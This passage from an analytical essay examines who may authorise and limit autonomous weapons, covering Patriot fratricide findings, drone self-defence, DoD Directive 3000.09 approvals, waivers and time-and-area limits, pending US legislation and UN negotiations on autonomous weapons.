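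In a 2005 report the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also criticised a largely automatic operating method and training that encouraged crews to trust the software. It noted that, with about 41,000 sorties and 60 Patriot units in the war, friendly aircraft came into view of the batteries millions of times. Even a very small chance of error each time could therefore cause deaths. Unlike a commander's decision to permit one attack, a mistaken rule in a fleet's software applies everywhere the same conditions occur.

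### Whether an uncrewed craft can defend itself

Self-defence allowed the Tornado's attackers to fire under any control order, so it matters whether self-defence also covers an uncrewed machine. The American instruction gives the right of unit self-defence to unit commanders and the right of individual self-defence to "military members". A drone is neither, so anything it does in self-defence has to be an exercise of some commander's right.

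A commander may plainly use a drone to defend his troops, but it is less clear whether he may kill someone to save the drone. The instruction's definition of a hostile act covers attacks on American forces, and a lone drone could count as part of those forces. But force in self-defence must also be proportionate, and killing someone may be disproportionate when no one's life is under threat.

Past incidents suggest that the United States treats the loss of an uncrewed craft as less serious than the loss of a crew. After Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because killing an estimated 150 people would not have been proportionate. In August 2022 an Iranian ship began towing an American sea drone in the Persian Gulf. The navy sent a patrol ship and a helicopter, and the Iranians released the drone without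 any shots being fired. Neither case settles the law, and because both drones were unarmed, neither raised the question of what force a drone may use to defend itself.

Arkin and colleagues propose robots that prioritise civilians' lives over their own survival. Self-defence, a common excuse for civilian deaths, would then no longer apply. But the losses could be expensive, because an enemy who knew that a drone would never resist could walk up to it and destroy it.

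A commander could take a middle course and allow uncrewed craft to shoot down missiles and other drones but not fire at people. American policy makes a similar distinction. It exempts some autonomous weapons from senior officials' approval if they defend drones against "materiel targets" under an operator's supervision.

### Approving a weapon and authorising its use

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. When the department first issued it in 2012, the Federation of American Scientists reported that its guidelines were meant to make unintended attacks less likely and less harmful. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons.

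Most new autonomous weapons need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before the forces receive it, the under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition.

The main exceptions to the extra review by senior officials are for operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and drones against sudden or massed attacks. These weapons may engage only materiel targets. A system like the Patriot would probably qualify, since it mostly defends fixed sites against missiles, yet it has one of the best-documented records of fatal error among partly automatic weapons. The directive still requires realistic testing for exempt weapons.

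Approving a weapon is different from authorising a mission. The three officials decide whether the forces may have the weapon at all and for what kinds of use. They don't decide that a particular captain may fire it at a particular boat. The directive separately requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to follow the applicable rules of engagement. Both conditions have to hold:

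Usable on this mission = Approved uses of the weapon ∩ Acts allowed by the mission's rules

Suppose senior officials have approved a drone for attacks on ships at sea. A combatant commander may permit it to attack enemy boats in a certain strait, because both the approval and his authority over the mission cover those attacks. He may not give the same drone a rule for attacking lorries in a town. The directive calls for a new senior review when a weapon's intended targets, missions, surroundings or algorithms differ substantially from those already approved. People can disagree about what counts as "substantially", and a commander in a hurry has a reason to see a new target as only slightly different.

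Counter-drone weapons offer a recent example of the same separation. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo of 28 September 2026 that speeds up the approval of equipment for shooting down drones. Lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days, and one service must accept another's test results. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. But the department said the memo did not change the rules on using the equipment. A unit could therefore receive a new jammer within weeks and still lack authority to use it.

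The memo also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon. The same practice would suit requests for permissive measures, where an officer who refuses one rarely has to account for the attacks the refusal prevented.

### Time, area and lost communications

Directive 3000.09 also limits what a weapon may do after launch. The weapon must complete its engagements within limits on time, area and other factors that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or request more operator input before continuing.

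This provision would only partly protect the television crew in the valley. Once the drone has lost its link, it cannot request input, so it must stop if it would otherwise exceed its limits. But losing the link does not by itself put the drone outside those limits. The commander's intentions had changed, but the drone could not receive the update. At 15:00 it would still be in the right valley, before the permission expired, attacking a kind of target he had approved.

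The 2012 edition was stricter about semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. It barred those on uncrewed craft from choosing new targets if they lost contact. That makes sense for a weapon that depends on a person for each target. The same rule would remove much of the reason for having an autonomous weapon, which is that it can keep operating when the enemy jams its communications.

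### Revisions and waivers

The 2023 edition may soon be superseded. The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive, and ordered a review every year after that. The update is meant to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", which is closely related to the dispute over who may change a weapon's rules. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The deadline was 3 September, and Vincent's December article on the new command does not mention an update. Neither article is an official register, so the department may have issued a revision with little publicity.

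Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to Hegseth, a week after the memorandum, that a rushed revision could lead to the deaths of American troops, allies and civilians. He also worried that an adversary might provoke an accident by manipulating a poorly tested weapon. A host country whose citizens had died might then close its bases or airspace to American forces. His argument is another reason to keep some approvals at a senior level, since a brigade commander cannot be expected to judge whether an accident would lose the United States a base.

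The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense, which also found it unclear whether any weapon had ever gone through the review. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, summarises a provision that requires the Secretary to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days, including the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The details can go in a classified annex. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive, so the public has little way to know how often it grants waivers.

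Congress could put the review into law, which would make it harder for a Secretary to abandon. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a text that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. The text would require the review, a way for operators to intervene or take manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. A central repository would collect failures and near misses. These records would help investigators establish why a weapon had fired. Investigators would also need the log of rule changes to find out who had made the attack possible.

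The text was not yet law in mid-November. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a motion to begin debate on the Senate bill failed 50 to 46 in July, while the House passed its own version. Staff were negotiating a compromise, and both bills would lapse if Congress did not finish by 3 January 2027.

### Limits that no commander can lift

The Senate text would also impose an absolute ban on using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. If it became law, no combatant commander or Secretary could approve an exception, so the software would not need a way to record one.

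International negotiators have considered limits of this kind for all autonomous weapons. The main talks take place in a group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty on arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The group works by consensus, so one government can block a text. States also do not share a definition of these weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

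In May 2023 the group agreed on a report that addressed all three limits a commander might set. It called on states, when necessary, to limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. Negotiators have since worked on a longer draft, called the rolling text, whose wording has changed between sessions. The 2023 wording is a firmer basis for comparison because the participating states accepted it, although it does not bind them as a treaty would.

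In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, went further by proposing a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can predict well enough. For other autonomous weapons, it wanted binding limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and on use where civilians are present.

| Limit | Example | Who can lift it |
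|---|---|---|
| Commander's restriction | No attacks near the pumping station | The commander who issued it, or a superior |
| Reserved act under the rules of engagement | An attack that needs the Secretary's approval | The authority to whom the rules reserve it |
| Scope of a weapon's approval | Ships only | Three senior officials, through a new review; the Deputy Secretary may waive most of that review |
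| National law | Proposed ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons | The legislature |
| Treaty | Proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people | No one within a state that the treaty binds, unless the state leaves it or the parties change it |

The options in the last two rows offer firmer protection but less flexibility. A treaty that banned autonomous attacks on people would protect the shepherd whom the software mistakes for a fighter. It would also prevent a drone without a link from firing on fighters who ambush a patrol, however many lives that might save. Supporters of a ban accept such losses partly because they doubt that anyone can confine an exception to clear cases. The broad readings of hostile intent in Iraq and Afghanistan lend some support to that doubt.

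Limits on duration and area are harder to set in a treaty. A rule that every autonomous weapon must operate for a limited time could mean ten minutes or ten days. If negotiators specify a number, it will be too long for a drone over a market and too short for a mine-hunting craft at sea. If they leave the number to each state, a government may let commanders choose it, and a commander who sets a limit of one hour can later extend it to three. The treaty would then require only that someone set a limit, and national rules would still have to determine who could extend it.
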